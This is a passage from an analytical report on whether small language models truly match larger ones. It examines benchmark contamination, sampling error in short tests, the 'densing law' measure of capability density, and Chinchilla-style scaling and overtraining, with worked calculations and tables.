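These models are all the same size, so the experiment tests what fine-tuning adds, not whether a small model matches a large one. It does suggest that many reported gains in small reasoning models come from abilities the base model already had. The use of Qwen is also a reason for some caution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) notes that even a random reward can raise Qwen models' scores. But Wang and Heckel report a similar pattern for several Llama models.

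### Leaks in 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually clear evidence, from four recent open base models, that contamination has not gone away. The researchers showed each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, and in one case it reproduced a typo from the original. None of this text was in the prompt, so the model had almost certainly trained on it.

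The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the official answer. ERNIE did this for 96% of the questions in HumanEval, 80% in GSM8K and 35% in the science test GPQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9% in HumanEval, under 1% in GSM8K and none in GPQA. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell from 78.0 to 76.5.

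The adjusted scores probably understate ERNIE's ability. Its GSM8K score dropped from 91% to 17%, but a modern model could surely solve many of the leaked problems without having seen them. But the strict rule also misses some leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval with more thorough checks, yet only 6% of it counts as leaked to ERNIE under this rule, presumably because the official solutions are written differently.

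Similar problems affect agent tests, on which some of the most recent small models do well. The same researchers ran Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. On nine of them, its output included grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests, while the earlier Kimi K3's did so on one task. The researchers also compared models' results on 89 familiar programming tasks with their results on MaxxBench, a set of slightly altered versions of the same tasks made by other researchers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 68%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 76% to 63%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so overfitting to the originals may not explain the whole drop.

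### Predicting AIME scores from MATH-500

A new contest guards against leaked questions only for models released before it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about the best scores attainable with a given amount of training compute, but it also includes a check for signs that AIME 2025 had leaked into models' training data. Every model in the sample came out after MATH-500, which could therefore have leaked into any of them, whereas AIME 2025 could have leaked only into models released after the contest in early February 2025. If it did, those later models should do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict.

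Let *y* be a model's AIME 2025 accuracy and *m* its MATH-500 accuracy, both as fractions. The researchers fitted the equation

logit(*y*) = α + β logit(*m*) + γ × (1 if the model came out after AIME 2025, otherwise 0).

The logit of *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that a straight line fits the data better. A positive γ means that the later models do better on AIME 2025 than expected. With 90 models, the estimate of γ was positive, but the p-value was 0.15, meaning that if there were no real shift, chance alone would produce an apparent shift at least this large about 15% of the time.

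The result is evidence against a large leak that raised AIME 2025 scores in most of the later models. It doesn't rule out a modest effect, as the researchers acknowledge, or a large effect in a few models. The method also can't detect contamination that raised both MATH-500 and AIME 2025 scores. If MATH-500 leaked more into the training data of later models than earlier ones, it would raise the later models' predicted AIME scores and hide a leak of AIME 2025. Even a clearly positive γ would be ambiguous, because developers might have got better at training models for hard contests. The sample came from leaderboards of frontier models, so it provides little evidence about small models.

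### Choosing the tests and the conditions

Suppose a small model gets 80% on reasoning questions and 40% on factual ones, while a large model gets 70% and 60%. The small model wins 70% to 67.5% on a test with three reasoning questions for every factual one, but loses 60% to 65% on a test with equal numbers of each. A developer who chooses the test can therefore determine which model scores higher, even without contamination.

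Results on real benchmarks can depend on how the questions are chosen. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly built 1,000-question tests using four methods of choosing questions. The method changed the models' scores and rankings, and in some pairs it reversed which model was ahead.

Test conditions can matter even more than the choice of questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues measured DeepSeekMath 7B at 19% on GSM8K with one standard prompt and 76% with another. The scoring software marks an answer wrong if it isn't in the expected format, which probably explains the lower score. The team also had to raise the limit on answer length from 256 tokens to 1,000, because some models were reaching the limit before they finished.

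Scores also depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time will solve it at least once in four independent attempts about 97% of the time, so a score that counts the best of four attempts can't be compared with a score from one. Access to tools also affects scores, because a test is easier for a model that can run a program to do its arithmetic.

### Sampling error in short contests

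Even a clean test, run under equal conditions, only estimates a model's ability. If a model gets a fraction *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

AIME has 30 questions, so a score of 94% has a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06/30), or about 4.3 points. The difference between two models that both score around 94% has a standard error of about 6 points if their errors are independent, so a lead of two or three points is very weak evidence that one model is better. Reducing the standard error of one score to one point would take about 560 questions.

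A contest with more problems measures a model's accuracy more precisely, but small gaps between models can still be due to chance. A model that solves 123 of 128 problems scores 96.1%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. A model that solves 120 scores 2.3 points lower, which is less than one standard error of the difference. This uncertainty matters for small reasoning models such as VibeThinker-3B, whose reputation rests heavily on contest results.

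Developers often average a model's score over many attempts at each problem. This is worth doing because a single run can be misleading. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that changing only the random numbers that determine which tokens the model picks can move an AIME score by as much as 15 points. But averaging can't remove the error that comes from having only 30 problems, since another year's contest might suit the model better or worse. A larger test would reduce this error, but it wouldn't correct for contamination and would make the wrong score look more precise.

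### What a sound comparison requires

The test questions should be new to both models. The safest are either written after both models finished training or kept private, as GSM1k was. A score on an old public test is much weaker evidence, even if the developer says it removed the questions from the training data.

The models should be tested with the same limits on attempts, answer length and tools, and with prompts that let each one answer in a form the scoring software accepts. The test should have enough questions to keep the standard error well below the difference that matters. Testing the models as released is fair when the claim is about which one to use today, but if it is about what fits into a given number of parameters, both should first get the same practice on that kind of test.

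Showing that a small model matches a larger one across different abilities requires separate scores for several of them, such as reasoning, factual recall, coding and long agent tasks, rather than a single test score or an average.

Finally, someone other than the developer should choose the tests and run them. Few of the cases in the previous section meet all of these conditions. Artificial Analysis compared Inkling Small with Inkling on many abilities under one protocol, but some of the tests, such as GPQA Diamond, had been public for years. Tong and colleagues used new questions for CogToM but tested only theory of mind. Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.6-27B beats the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has weaker support. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of 500 problems, Alibaba's own measurements show a one-point lead, but the standard error of each score is almost two points.

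## Capability density and the claim that it doubles every few months

When a small model matches a large one on a test, the resulting ratio applies only to those two models and that test. Xiao Chaojun and colleagues at Tsinghua University wanted a measure, applicable to every model, of how much ability its developer had got out of each parameter. In a December 2024 preprint they defined one, now called *capability density*, and reported that the highest density among open models was doubling about every three months. They named the trend the densing law. If it held for another year, an ability that now takes 70 billion parameters would take only 5 to 7 billion.

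### How the calculation works

The method starts from a series of reference models, all trained by one recipe, which have a density of 1 by definition. To measure some other model, the team works out how large a reference model would have to be to get the same score. That is the model's *effective parameter size*, and dividing it by the actual size gives the density:

density = effective parameter size / actual parameter size

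A 9-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 27-billion-parameter reference model would have a density of 3.

Nobody can train a reference model at every possible size, so the team fits two curves to the ones it has. The first predicts the loss on the test items, L, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

The second predicts the score S from the loss. It is S-shaped (a sigmoid), because a very weak model scores at the level of guessing and a very strong one can't score above the maximum:

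S = d + c / (1 + exp(γ(L − ℓ)))

Here d is the score from guessing, d + c is the highest possible score, ℓ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and γ sets how steep the curve is. The team fitted this curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, including partly trained versions of its own MiniCPM-3 models. It then used the curve to predict the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters, and the predictions were fairly accurate.

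To get an effective size, the team runs both curves backwards. The score gives a loss, and the loss gives a number of parameters, on the assumption that the reference model trains on D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

L = ℓ + (1/γ) ln((c + d − S)/(S − d))

effective size = (a / (L − b/D₀ᵝ))^(1/α)

A hypothetical 4-billion-parameter model scores 70% on a test with four options per question. The constants are invented to keep the arithmetic simple: a = 0.4 with N in billions, α = 0.34, b/D₀ᵝ = 0.3, d = 0.25, c = 0.75, γ = 10 and ℓ = 0.55. A score of 70% corresponds to a loss of 0.55 + 0.1 × ln(0.30/0.45), or 0.509. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.209 for the part of the loss that depends on size. The effective size is then (0.4/0.209) raised to the power 1/0.34, or about 6.7 billion parameters. Dividing this by the actual 4 billion gives a density of 1.7.

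The same 4-billion-parameter model would get very different densities if it scored higher or lower:

| Score | Loss | Part that depends on size | Effective size | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.563 | 0.263 | 3.4 billion | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.509 | 0.209 | 6.7 billion | 1.7 |
| 80% | 0.449 | 0.149 | 18 billion | 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.363 | 0.063 | 232 billion | 58 |

### The preprint and the journal version

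The preprint covers 29 open base models, starting with Meta's first Llama in February 2023. It uses five tests: MMLU, BBH for reasoning, MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming. The first Llama had a density below 0.1, so a reference model less than a tenth of its size would have scored as well. By 2024, Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached densities of about 3, which gives them effective sizes of roughly 27 and 12 billion parameters.

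The team then drew a line through the record-holders, the models with the highest density up to each date. With t in days since the first Llama, it fitted

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

and found A ≈ 0.0073, which means a doubling every ln 2/0.0073 ≈ 95 days. Using MMLU alone, it also compared models from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The doubling time fell from about 144 days to 95.

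Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models of 2024 but not among the densest. The team attributes the low density of the largest models to cost, since few developers can afford to train a 405-billion-parameter model as thoroughly as a small one. Most models made by pruning or distilling a larger one were also less dense than the original.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the journal version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. The difference from the earlier figure of 95 days compounds over time. Density grows about 14-fold a year at the old rate and 11-fold at the new one, and over the 26 months of the journal's data it grows about 320-fold and 170-fold. The later figure is the better one to quote because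 it rests on more models and a longer period.

Several of the preprint's authors work at ModelBest, which develops small models, and the team makes the MiniCPM series. MiniCPM models helped set the standard for measuring density, and one of them was also among the densest models in the preprint. It would be better for someone else to choose the reference models, although this overlap is no reason to think the numbers are wrong.

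### Small gains in score, large gains in density

The effective size is very sensitive to the loss. With α near 0.34, halving the part of the loss that depends on size multiplies the effective size by 2^(1/0.34), or nearly 8. Cutting that part by only 21% doubles the density, so a claim that density doubled in 3.5 months can describe a change that would sound much less dramatic if reported as a fall in loss.

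Both descriptions are true. For a user limited by parameter count, the size of the reference model that would do the same job is the right measure. But converting a benchmark score into a reference-model size magnifies measurement error. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. In the worked example, an error of that size would change the density by a quarter to a third.

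The problem gets much worse near the top of a test. In the example, an infinitely large reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 0.3, because b/D₀ᵝ doesn't shrink as the model grows. That loss corresponds to a score of 94.3%. As a model's score approaches 94.3%, its effective size grows without limit, and above that score it has no effective size. Two extra points raise the density by 18% for a model that scores 70%, but multiply it by 4.6 for one that scores 90%.

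A trend in density is therefore meaningful only while scores stay well below the highest score the reference series could reach. According to the preprint, models will soon do well on its five tests, and researchers will have to keep replacing the tests. Each new set of tests requires new curves, so a density of 5 on one set may not equal a density of 5 on another.

### Longer training

The reference models are trained on 1 trillion tokens, but recent small models are trained on far more. If a developer uses the reference recipe for a 4-billion-parameter model but trains it long enough to reduce the data term in the example from 0.3 to 0.2, the model's loss falls from 0.55 to 0.45. A reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need 18 billion parameters to match that loss, so the new model has a density of 4.5, even though the developer has not improved the architecture, the data or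 the training method.

Something like this accounts for much of the real trend. The preprint attributes the rise in density largely to more and better training data. It cites Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for the first Llama. For a model of the same size, that takes nearly 11 times the training compute.

Benjamin and Lawrence, in the blog post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), raise the same doubt in a footnote. They ask why the law counts parameters rather than compute, and whether it could result from developers using more and more compute on small models. They also object that the team calibrated its measure on tiny in-house models and didn't control for obvious confounders. They don't name the confounders, so these objections are hard to assess, but the question about compute is a good one.

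Some evidence on the doubling claim comes from the study in which Zhang and colleagues also checked for leaked AIME questions. They plotted models' scores after post-training against pretraining compute, drew a curve that 98% of the models fell below, and checked whether it still held for models released in the following months, up to March 2025. It held on BBH, MMLU-Pro and two other tests, where the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On the hardest problems in MATH, newer models beat the curve more often than the expected 2%.

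So over those months, the best scores for a given amount of training compute improved little on BBH but did improve in mathematics. A developer can still raise a model's density on a test like BBH by training a small model for longer. That is useful for everyone who runs the model afterwards, but it takes more training compute. The comparison covers less than a year, so we can't tell from it how much of the 170-fold growth came from longer training.

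### The tests and the record-holders

The preprint measures only base models, partly because instruction data may resemble the test questions. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that developers also train base models on material that prepares them for the tests. The preprint acknowledges this problem and leaves it for later work. In the worked example, raising the score from 63% to 70%, about the gain that such training produced on MMLU, increases the density by about 60%.

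The programming tests are also exposed to *soft contamination*, meaning near-copies of test questions. One study found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP and 76% of those in CodeForces, another programming test. In controlled experiments, training on such duplicates raised scores by up to 22 points. Scores rose by about as much on other problems from the same benchmark, but usually not on related benchmarks. A gain of 20 points, from 60% to 80%, multiplies the density in the example by more than five.

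Even with clean tests, a model's measured density depends heavily on which tests are used. MiniCPM5-2B is a 2.6-billion-parameter model from OpenBMB, the open-source group that worked with the Tsinghua team on the densing law. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 15 on the September version of the Intelligence Index, the same as its estimated score for Qwen3.5 9B, which is roughly four times the size. By that score, MiniCPM5-2B is about four times as dense. But it did much worse than the Qwen model on two individual tests, answering 8% of the factual questions in AA-Omniscience correctly, against 16%, and solving 9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 29%. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no growth in density over time on questions about obscure facts.

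The densing law also describes the best models, because the team fitted its line to the record-holders. A developer who picks an open model at random can't expect it to have twice the density of one picked at random 3.5 months earlier. Record densities also tend to rise just because more models are released. Suppose the median density never changed, and one standard deviation in either direction meant a factor of two. The densest of 5 models would typically have about 2.2 times the median density, and the densest of 50 about 4.8 times. Many more developers release small models now than in early 2023, which probably explains some of the trend.

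The line's good fit is less impressive than it looks, because records can only go up and a straight line will usually fit such a series fairly well. The preprint reports an R² of 0.912, meaning that the line accounts for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the records.

### Other estimates of the speed

The outside estimates use different measures, so they can support the trend's direction and rough speed but can't confirm the 3.5-month figure.

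*Small models, big threats* (2026), a paper on the safety of models that need little compute, takes the simplest approach, which uses no curves. It plots the size of every open model above a given benchmark score at each date. The size needed for a given score has fallen over time, and Llama models of every size class have improved, with the classes drawing closer together at around 45%. The paper warns that many people suspect developers of overfitting their models to such benchmarks. These results support the claim that models need fewer parameters than before, without the magnification that comes from inverting a curve.

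The model pairs in the earlier section on matches allow a similar check. If the size needed for a given score shrinks by a factor of r over m months, it has halved every m/log₂ r months.

| From | To | Months | Ratio of total parameters | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540B | Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 24 | 142 | 3.4 months |
| Chinchilla, 70B | Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | about 24 | 18 | about 6 months |
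| Qwen3 235B A22B | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 9 | 9 | 2.8 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | K2 Horizon 7B | about 7 | 4.4 | 3.3 months |

A trend measured from PaLM has almost exactly the rate in the densing law, while one measured from Chinchilla, which was less oversized, is only a little over half as fast. A trend that starts with oversized models will look steep, and the first Llama, with a density below 0.1, is a low starting point.

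The two newest pairs extend beyond April 2025, when the journal's data end, and show no sign of a slowdown. But people notice such pairs because the ratio is striking, so these comparisons tend to make the halving time look short. The pairs also consist of finished models, after post-training, and several of today's best small models reason at length before they answer. The team's measurements of the densing law cover neither post-training nor this lengthy reasoning.

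A cruder index shows much slower growth. The consultancy AIMultiple calculated what it calls *intelligence density* by dividing the benchmark scores of 99 models by the resources they use (active parameters, training compute and price). With 2023 set at 100, the index reached 155 in 2024, 715 in 2025 and 1,468 in 2026, which works out to a doubling about every nine months. Even this growth rate may be too high, because AIMultiple switched from a standard to an advanced set of benchmarks between 2024 and 2025, the year with the largest jump. The index grows more slowly than the densing law partly because a percentage score can't go above 100, whereas effective size has no upper limit.

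*Information Capacity* (2025) measures how well a model compresses text relative to the computation this takes, instead of using exam questions. The measure includes the efficiency of the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Developers have less reason to train for compression than for exam questions, and models of different sizes in the same series get similar values, as they should on a measure of efficiency. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 scored highest on several kinds of text, ahead of recent dense models such as Qwen3. But the ranking changed when the text was computer code instead of English, so this measure also depends on the test material. Because it is based on predicting text, it may miss gains in solving problems.

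Some of the evidence cited as confirmation doesn't measure capability per parameter. BestHub's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus* cites an 88.6-day doubling time from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. That figure is for the length of the tasks that leading models can complete and doesn't account for model size, so its similarity to the doubling time claimed for capability density could be a coincidence. The article also cites Meta's claim that Muse Spark matched an older Llama model with less than a tenth of the training compute, but that is a single comparison and it concerns compute, not parameters.

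### Which size to divide by

The "actual size" of a dense model is a single number, but density for a mixture-of-experts model could be measured per total parameter, per active parameter, per byte of memory, or per unit of compute used to produce an answer. The choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

Ling 3.0 Tiny is a good example. It has 7.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active. On the September index it scored 16, a point above the dense MiniCPM5-2B, and it wrote about 56,000 tokens per task where MiniCPM wrote 19,000. Treating the two scores as equal, the denser model is simply the one that uses less:

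| Density per unit of | MiniCPM5-2B | Ling 3.0 Tiny | Denser model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.6 billion | 7.9 billion | MiniCPM, by a factor of 3 |
| Active parameters | 2.6 billion | 1.3 billion | Ling, by a factor of 2 |
| Memory, both at 16 bits | 5.2 GB | 15.8 GB | MiniCPM, by a factor of 3 |
| Memory, Ling at 4 bits | 5.2 GB | about 4 GB | Ling, by a factor of 1.3 |
| Compute for the tokens written per task | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | MiniCPM, by a factor of 1.5 |

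Someone with a small laptop will care most about memory. vLLM's *inclusionAI/Ling-3.0-tiny*, a guide to running the model, lists official versions at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The 4-bit version needs less memory than MiniCPM does at 16 bits, but MiniCPM would need only about 1.3 GB at 4 bits. A fair comparison of density per byte would need scores for both models at the same precision, since storing parameters in fewer bits can reduce accuracy.

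Active parameters determine the arithmetic per token, but speed also depends on how many experts a chip has to read from memory. As Erdil works out, that number depends on how many requests the chip handles at once. If a model has E experts and uses one in s of them for each token, a batch of b tokens needs on average E × (1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ) of them, assuming that experts are chosen independently for each token. Each of Ling's mixture-of-experts layers has 128 experts and uses 8 per token, so s is 16. Each layer needs 8 experts at a time for a single user, about 82 for 16 simultaneous users, and about 126 for 64. On a home computer, Ling therefore reads about as much memory as a 1.3-billion-parameter model would, while on a busy server it reads about as much as a 7.9-billion-parameter model would.

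Total parameters seem to predict a model's factual knowledge better than active parameters do. Benjamin and Lawrence report that in Li's data on mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 79% of the variation in factual scores and active parameters for 51%. They think the gap is partly an artifact of the narrow range of active counts, but total parameters were also the better predictor in their own checks.

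Of these measures, only compute per answer takes the length of the answer into account. Ling does half as much arithmetic per token as MiniCPM but writes three times as many tokens, so it uses about 50% more compute on a task. Long reasoning can raise a model's score without changing its parameters, so the preprint suggests moving to a density based on compute, which divides the compute a reference model would need for the same result by the compute actually used.

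## Longer training and better data

A developer can make a small model more capable without adding parameters by training it on more or better text. Formulas fitted to hundreds of training runs predict how much a model gains from more text, but the small models that best match larger ones perform well above those predictions. Better data and training methods must explain part of the difference, and practice on the tests probably explains some of it too.

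### The Chinchilla formula

Until 2022, developers spent most of their extra computing power on larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Their formula for the final loss has the same kind of size and data terms as the densing-law calculation, plus a constant E:

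L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on limited text. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from the experiments.

More training reduces the third term but does nothing to the second, so a small model's loss can never fall below E + A/Nᵅ.

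The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens. Since compute is about 6ND, a model with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when the decrease in loss from the extra parameters equals the increase from the missing tokens, which happens when αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. Because α and β are similar, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. The best ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

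By that standard, Gopher, with about one token per parameter, was much too large for its training. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the test's 57 subjects and worse in four. It also outperformed Gopher on 58 of 62 BIG-bench tasks.

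Chinchilla's better performance than Gopher is unusually good evidence that a small model can beat a large one, because DeepMind trained both on text from the same collection. But Gopher was four times too large for its compute, and a developer can gain from correcting that mistake only once.

### How many tokens a small model needs

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colors of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula's constants. DeepMind's original constants fit these points poorly. Those constants also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and DeepMind's other two methods supported that figure.

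There were two causes. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to raise the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The two versions are:

- original, as printed: L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28
- corrected: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected constants bring the best ratio back to about 20 training tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another flaw: DeepMind's parameter counts differ by up to 15% from those implied by its descriptions of the models. But the ratio stayed close to 20 whichever counts they used.

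The two versions give very different answers about small models. Suppose a developer wants a 7-billion-parameter model to reach the same loss as a 70-billion-parameter one trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Size term, 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Size term, 7 billion | 0.183 | 0.182 |
| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
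| Data term the 7-billion model would need | 0.064 | −0.025 |

With either set of constants, the small model starts about 0.10 behind and must make that up by reducing its data term. With the original constants, it can do so by training on about 40 trillion tokens, which lowers the data term to 0.064 and takes 2.8 times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model. With the corrected constants, the data term would have to fall below zero, which no amount of text can achieve.

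The same calculation for other model sizes shows how quickly training compute rises. The middle column uses DeepMind's unrounded constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in the paper's source file. The figures in brackets are training compute relative to the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Size of the smaller model | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
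| 35 billion | 2.4 trillion tokens (0.8×) | 2.6 trillion (0.9×) | 3.6 trillion (1.3×) |
| 14 billion | 7.4 trillion (1.1×) | 10 trillion (1.5×) | about 140 trillion (20×) |
| 7 billion | 40 trillion (2.8×) | 106 trillion (7.6×) | impossible |

The rounding alone changes the estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model from 40 trillion tokens to 106 trillion, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The corrected constants are also uncertain. The standard error of B is more than half its value, and all of DeepMind's runs used far fewer tokens per parameter than the 5,700 that the 40-trillion case requires.

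But other fits also suggest a limit. With the corrected constants, the smallest model that could ever catch up has about 11 billion parameters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits its constants only to the smaller runs in the same data, which gives a minimum of about 23 billion.

A developer who keeps the 2022 recipe can probably halve a model's size with a modest amount of extra training compute. A tenfold reduction would either require far more compute or be impossible. Developers have matched older models' test scores with models far more than ten times smaller, so they must have changed something besides the length of training.

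### Why developers train past the optimum

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it does not account for the cost of running the finished model. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) departs from the ratio for this reason. Under DeepMind's rule, a 10-billion-parameter model would train on about 200 billion tokens, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion.

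The table above can be used to calculate when training a smaller model for longer reduces total compute. With the corrected constants, the 35-billion-parameter model takes 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and the 70-billion-parameter model takes 5.9 × 10²³. The smaller model saves 70 billion operations on every token it processes, half of what the larger one uses. This offsets the extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a service handling 10 billion tokens a day would reach in about eight months. The smaller model also needs half the memory from the start.

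Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) generalized this calculation in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, minimizing the total compute for training and use. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens would save 17% of the compute by training a 7-billion model for longer. For the quality of a 30-billion model and 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. These estimates are probably too high, because the calculation uses DeepMind's original constants, which exaggerate the benefit of extra text.

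Sardana and colleagues also tested whether small models eventually stop learning. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, always on fresh text. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end. Average scores on a broad set of tests also kept improving. However, each further reduction in loss took many more tokens than the last, and formulas fitted only to runs of ordinary length overestimated progress in the long runs.

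Long training can also make a model harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. After the same kind of instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that the parameters become more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues, so fine-tuning damages more of what the model has learned.

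This drawback doesn't seem to have deterred developers. Alibaba trained Qwen3-1.7B on about seven times as many tokens per parameter as the longer OLMo run and still got a useful assistant. A different training schedule or gentler post-training may avoid most of the damage, or the model might have been even better with a shorter run.

### LLaMA-65B and Qwen3-1.7B

Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.4% on MMLU in February 2023. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 62.6% for the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, released in April 2025, which has 1/38 as many parameters. If the model size needed for a score of about 63% fell at a steady rate over those 26 months, it halved about every five months, which is slower than the densing law predicts.

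Training compute fell much less than parameter count. LLaMA-65B trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and used 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen3-1.7B trained on 36 trillion tokens and used 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so the larger model used only 1.5 times as much compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach the score would halve about every 45 months.

A wider set of models shows the same thing. These are base models, one for each year:

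| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.5% |
| LLaMA-65B | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 63.4% |
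| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 62.6% |

From Gopher onwards, model size falls by a factor of 165 while compute and score hardly change. By the Chinchilla formula, extra training tokens should be a very poor substitute for the lost parameters. With the corrected constants, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens only matches the loss of a 3.0-billion model trained on 1.4 trillion. With the original constants, it matches that of a 5.5-billion model. Longer training therefore explains a factor of about two or three in the 38-fold reduction, and something else must explain the remaining factor of 12 to 22.

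With the old recipe, a developer could have reached the loss predicted for Qwen3-1.7B using between 1/9 and 1/34 of its training compute, by choosing a larger model and a shorter run. Despite this inefficiency, Qwen3-1.7B matched LLaMA-65B on MMLU with slightly less compute. The recipe had therefore improved, even though the two models used similar amounts of compute, and Alibaba used the improvement to make the model smaller.

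This estimate assumes that equal MMLU scores mean equal ability, which is doubtful. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that newer models have been trained much more on this kind of question. Meta also found that a brief round of instruction training raised LLaMA-65B's score from 63.4% to 68.9%, which is between Alibaba's figures for Qwen3-1.7B (62.6%) and Qwen3-4B (73.0%). Alibaba included synthetic instructions and question-and-answer text in Qwen3's pretraining, so the tuned LLaMA is arguably the fairer comparison. Using it reduces the size ratio from 38 to somewhere between 16 and 38.

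On other tests, though, the small model is far ahead. Qwen3-1.7B scores 75% on the school word problems in GSM8K, against 51% for LLaMA-65B, and 44% on the harder MATH test, against 11%. The two companies used different prompts, and some of the gap may come from contamination or training on similar problems, but it seems too large for these to explain all of it. The better training recipe appears to have helped most in mathematics and similar subjects.

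### The best scores for a given amount of compute

Comparing a few chosen models can mislead, but Zhang and colleagues provide broader evidence. They used about 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard to estimate the best scores at a given amount of pretraining compute. Over time, this estimate barely moved on BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR (a test of reasoning about short stories), moved somewhat on IFEval (a test of following instructions), and rose on the hardest problems in MATH.

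The leaderboard closed in March 2025, so the team then tested about 2,400 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. On most tests, the boundary fitted to the older models still lay above the best of the new ones, again with MATH as the main exception. Even on MATH, the improvement came mainly in models trained with a lot of compute, with little sign of it in those trained with less.

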